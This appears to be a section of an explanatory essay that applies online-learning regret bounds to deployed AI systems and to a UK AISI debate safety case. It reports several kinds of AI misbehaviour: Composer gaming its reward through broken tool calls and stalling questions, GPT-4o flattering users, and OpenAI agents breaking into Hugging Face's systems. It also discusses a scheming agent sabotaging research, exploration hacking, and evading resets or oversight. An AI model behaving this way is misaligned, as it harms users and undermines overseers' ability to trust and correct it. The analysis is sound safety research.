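| | Update every 1.5 hours | Update every 2 hours |
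|---|---|---|
| Decisions between updates, k | 25 million | 33 million |
| Updates in a year, T/k | 5,840 | 4,380 |
| k√T | 9.6 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| √(kT) | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| k√T as a multiple of T | 65 | 87 |
| √(kT) as a share of T | 1.3% | 1.5% |

With ρ and the constant both set to 1, Christiano's bound of k√T is far above T, the largest possible regret. At this traffic, it would fall below T only after 4,300 to 7,600 years. The better rate for delayed feedback, √(kT), is well below T after one year. But if the constant DG is 100, as in the earlier examples, the bound with this better rate becomes useful only after 10,000 updates, or roughly two years. Both figures also come from applying a convex theorem to a network it doesn't cover.

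Counting decisions instead of hours makes a large difference to Christiano's bound, k√T, which is below T only when a system has had more updates than it makes decisions between updates. Doubling the traffic doubles k but leaves the number of updates unchanged, so a busier service takes longer to reach a useful bound. The ratio of √(kT) to T doesn't change with traffic, because it equals one divided by the square root of the number of updates.

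This makes it possible to estimate the second ratio for systems whose traffic is secret. For a model updated four times a year, √(kT) after one year is half the worst case, whether the model answers a thousand requests a day or a billion.

### An agent that avoided recorded failures

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands as an agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. They collect billions of tokens from users' interactions, turn the users' responses into rewards, update all the weights, and test the updated model for regressions before release.

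At that pace, Composer would have about 1,750 updates a year, which puts √(kT) at 2.4% of T. Cursor doesn't publish the number of decisions. k√T would be below T only if there were fewer than 1,750 decisions between updates, and each decision would then have to average more than half a million tokens. That is very unlikely when most interactions are short.

Updating more often wouldn't necessarily help. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and they need large batches to make progress, so each update requires many decisions. Users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer before returning to the user, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result.

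In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measure quality better than acceptance alone because they include some later effects, but an edit with an unnoticed security flaw also stays in the code.

Composer twice learned to get a better reward without doing better work:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
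- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward.

In the first case, a comparator chosen by recorded loss would also have made broken calls, so low regret against it would not have been evidence that the system worked well.

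Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than on a benchmark, because real users are trying to get something done. They conclude that a higher reward means a better model if the reward accurately measures what users want. Both cheats would leave a user's work unfinished, so users had reason to complain. The argument is weaker when users like the harmful behavior.

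### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior.

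OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had recognized the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, April 29, about five days after the release began, and that paying users were to follow later that day.

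OpenAI doesn't say how many messages the model answered in those days. If the number were a billion a day, the model would have made about five billion decisions before the company corrected the error. The correction came from people who recognized the problem and replaced the model, not from training. Normal updates were much slower. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, which by the ratio above puts √(kT) at about 45% of T.

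More frequent training on the same ratings would probably have made the problem worse. Suppose the old model got a thumbs-down on 10% of rated replies and the sycophantic one on 8%. The new model then has negative regret against the old one on those ratings, even if it does more harm. An algorithm that minimized this loss would have moved further toward flattery. The ratings did contain useful information, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They became dangerous when they had too much influence relative to other signals.

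Most flattering replies do little damage, but ρ is the largest stake of any decision, so a single reply that pushes someone toward an irreversible act can determine its value. In this case, OpenAI found that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

### Damage that was complete before anyone traced it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is useful evidence about how quickly agents can do damage and how long people take to find out, although the agents weren't a product that learned from its users.

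About 700 agents took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. The estimate came from METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that investigated the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
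| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and a week after the main activity ended. Feedback about the breach couldn't have changed the agents' weights before then. If 700 agents each make one decision a minute, they make about a million a day, so k would be around nine million. The rate is an assumption, but k grows with the number of agents running at once, even if people take just as long to notice a problem.

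Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes cases like this one. The agents gained access to another company's systems and some of its private data within three days. Retraining can make a repeat less likely but can't make that data private again. Nobody has published a figure for the damage, so the incident doesn't give a value for ρ. But it shows that ρ depends on what an agent can reach as well as on its task, since the task here was only a test.

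### Why these records don't measure regret

None of these companies reports regret, and ordinary operation doesn't reveal it, because users respond only to the output they receive. An A/B test comes closest to measuring it, by running an older model on similar traffic over the same period. Because each group of users keeps its own version, the test can also capture some of the ways a model changes later requests. But it compares the learner with only one policy that the company already had, and a learner can beat last month's model every month and still have high regret against a policy that nobody has found.

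Companies also choose what to publish. Cursor reports percentage improvements and two reward problems it caught, but its account can't include problems that its monitoring missed. OpenAI described two mistakes in some detail, but only after outsiders had noticed them. For the Hugging Face incident, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own timeline of related events runs from May 12 to July 19.

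## A safety case that uses the regret bound

A developer could use a regret bound to argue in advance that a system is safe, even without measuring regret. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, sketched a safety case that does this. In a safety case, developers set out step by step, with evidence for each step, why they believe a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The system in their sketch is hypothetical, and some of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

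The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. Developers then reset the data center.

The agent learns through debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct and a judge rewards the more convincing one. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors, so people (or a model that imitates them) may be able to judge work they couldn't check unaided. During deployment, every action goes through a debate, and developers retrain the agent on the results every k steps. They use the finished paper only if it also passes n separate debates.

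The argument makes four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither side could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, throughout deployment.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of ε.

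### A bound with two terms

Buhl and colleagues use the regret bound in the deployment part of their argument. They rely on continued training to show that the error rate won't drift, and on Christiano's low-stakes condition and his bound of O(ρk√T) to show that the setting can tolerate that rate.

That bound assumes a perfect training objective. Debate isn't one, because judges make mistakes and training only approaches the equilibrium. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest a regret bound of

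O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The added term, ρε′T, covers the errors that remain even in equilibrium. A fraction ε′ of the T decisions may be wrong, and each wrong decision can cost up to ρ. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the bound is:

| Decisions T | ρk√T | ρε′T | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

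The two terms are equal at a million decisions. After that the linear term is larger, and the average never falls below 0.01. More frequent updates would shrink only the √T term, so reducing the long-run error rate requires better feedback.

Buhl and colleagues say a more precise version of their claim "could" use this formula, but they don't prove the formula. The √T term has the same gap as Christiano's argument, which needs a loss that is convex in the weights.

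Even a proven bound wouldn't keep the error rate below ε in every run, because it limits total regret without restricting when errors happen. If each run has 1,000 actions and each bad action adds 1 to the regret, the bound allows 20,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs, enough for 20 runs in which every action is wrong. For the first run alone, it allows about 326 bad actions.

### Resetting before errors add up

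Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a maximally competent adversary had chosen it, because the agent might be scheming and might err only where the judges can't catch it. They argue that effective sabotage would still take at least Z bad actions within a single run. If the agent takes fewer than that before the reset, it has to start over.

The safety case describes it as straightforward to show that Z bad actions are unlikely, by calculating the expected number from the error rate ε and the number of actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.01 and Z is 30. The expected number of bad actions is 10, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 5 million. With two runs a day, the chance that any run in a year reaches 30 is about 1 in 6,600. Without resets, the total number of bad actions would reach 30 after about three runs.

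The result is very different if errors cluster:

| How the errors occur | Average error rate | Runs with at least 30 bad actions | Expected number in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 1 in 5 million | 0.00015 |
| On half of all actions in every 50th run | 1% | 1 in 50 | 15 |
| Exactly 30 in every third run | 1% | 1 in 3 | 243 |

The expected number of errors per run is 10 in every row, so it can't show that the agent is safe. By itself, an average error rate of 1% guarantees only that at most a third of runs reach 30 errors. The assumption of independent errors is also hard to reconcile with the assumption of a competent adversary, which would save its errors for a run in which it could succeed.

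Frequent updates help only with errors that the debates catch. If k is 10 and one update fixes the problem, a burst ends after 10 bad actions, well short of 30. But if the judges miss an error, they reward it, and further training makes it more likely.

The judges' mistakes are probably correlated as well. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that human biases are highly correlated across time and across judges. This also weakens the final check on the paper. If each of five debates independently has a 10% chance of missing a flaw, all five miss it once in 100,000 papers, but if they share a blind spot, all five could miss it once in ten.

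Buhl and colleagues list other ways this part of the case could fail. Online training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer actions to do harm. If Z fell from 30 to 15 in the example, even independent errors would reach 15 in about 8% of runs. The agent could also mislead researchers gradually over many papers without making a false statement. It could interfere with the reset or its own training. Separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because they use the same underlying model.

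Resets also conflict with continued training. If developers keep the updated weights, information from one run carries over to the next. If they discard them, the agent can't learn from earlier runs, and the regret bound starts over, so in the example it allows up to 326 bad actions in each run.

Replying to comments on the version that Buhl and colleagues posted online, one author agreed that the low-stakes claim was "the weakest part" of the sketch. They had spent less time on it because they ultimately hope to extend the argument to high-stakes settings. The author was especially concerned that the deployment rules might not hold, for instance if the agent persuaded someone to relax them.

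### What the sketch takes for granted

Three steps have no proof:

- **Training reaches an approximate global equilibrium.** Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can quickly find the equilibria of games small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence, since debate between neural networks isn't such a game. Gradient descent might also stop at a local minimum, and they have no good evidence that it won't.
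- **The agent tries the strategies that would earn the most reward.** A debater might avoid a strong counterargument so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training would then have almost nothing to learn from, as with the policy that almost never tried the good action. The sketch requires "exploration guarantees" against this, but Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain them.
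- **Online updates keep the error rate low.** Their reason is that the agent faces the same pressure toward honesty in deployment as in training. This doesn't show how quickly it would recover after a change in its inputs.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the same research program, Pfau also called existing ways of supervising such systems inadequate, even leaving deception aside. UK AISI expects, in its research agenda, that such theoretical guarantees will be one part of a safety case, alongside tests of a model's behavior and studies of its internals.

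### A proof that the game rewards correct answers

The sketch relied on a debate protocol that was then unpublished. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later presented the protocol and a proof that it rewards correct answers under certain conditions.

Older protocols had trouble with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard subclaims and neither side can tell which one is false. For example, a debater could argue that a large composite number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and asserting that each range contains none. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor, which would reveal the false assertion, may take far too long.

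In the new protocol, a prover breaks the question into subclaims and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover picks a subclaim to break down further and earns a reward if it correctly identifies whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can spread its uncertainty across all the subclaims, so the prover has nothing to exploit.

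Besides equilibrium, the theorem requires that the prover be able to answer every subclaim correctly and that the conclusion not depend too delicately on any of them. The second condition is called stability, and it has a factor s. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most p, the conclusion changes with probability at most sp. For instance, if two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most of them do has s = 4.

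Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover is then right on more than a fraction 1 − 5δ of questions, where δ is a tolerance. For an error rate of 1%, δ must be 0.002. But with d levels of subclaims, the debaters must be within δ/s^(d+1) of equilibrium, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. With s = 4 and five levels, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each of the two conditions on subclaims can also fail on at most about one question in two million.

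The theorem therefore supports the claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct, but it sets a very demanding standard for showing that training has reached equilibrium. Stability matters less for safety than for usefulness, because an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover when an argument is unstable, though correct answers may also lose.

The proof runs online gradient descent on convex losses to construct the estimator's probabilities. It does not train a network, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that ordinary training would find one. The limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level, which is about a billion when q is 10. UK AISI lists this exponential growth as an open problem and thinks it is probably unavoidable.

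The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. Stability may also be hard to establish for real arguments. Because a proof may not be possible, UK AISI has called for experiments on how small disturbances affect such protocols.

### Whether training finds the equilibrium

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, but the models didn't learn the behavior the theory predicts. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in two others. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims.

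The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the question, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0.5.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, and deny that scale explains it. Yet they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checking as likely causes, and they say the results don't refute the theory. The main experiment ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, for at most 20 updates. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment is weak evidence about where longer training would lead. It does show that a game with the right equilibrium isn't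 enough to make models learn to play that equilibrium.

### Whether the agent tries its best arguments

In the online discussion of Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a critic argued that it moves most of the difficulty into the exploration guarantees. Suppose an AI knows a password that people can check but could never guess. The AI would be rewarded for revealing it, but if it never does, training has nothing to reinforce. To rule this out, developers would need a way to make an AI reveal anything it knows that they can verify. The critic thought this was nearly as hard as alignment.

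The critic also doubted that developers could tell when training had gone far enough, because more training would probably always improve the debaters a little. The sketch proposes looking for diminishing returns, but a large gap can remain even when improvement is slow, as with the policy that had a tiny gradient.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models deliberately trained to hold back can keep reinforcement learning from bringing out their abilities, so the assumption can fail, at least in models trained this way.

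### Keeping the case up to date

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. It argues that developers mostly use these safety cases to justify a finished system, and rarely to manage hazards throughout its life. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which includes training and debate throughout deployment and suggests regular outside checks that the company follows its own rules. But online training can change the error rate and the number of bad actions that sabotage requires. Buhl and colleagues recognize that Z could fall during deployment, but they don't say how developers would notice or how often they should re-estimate it.
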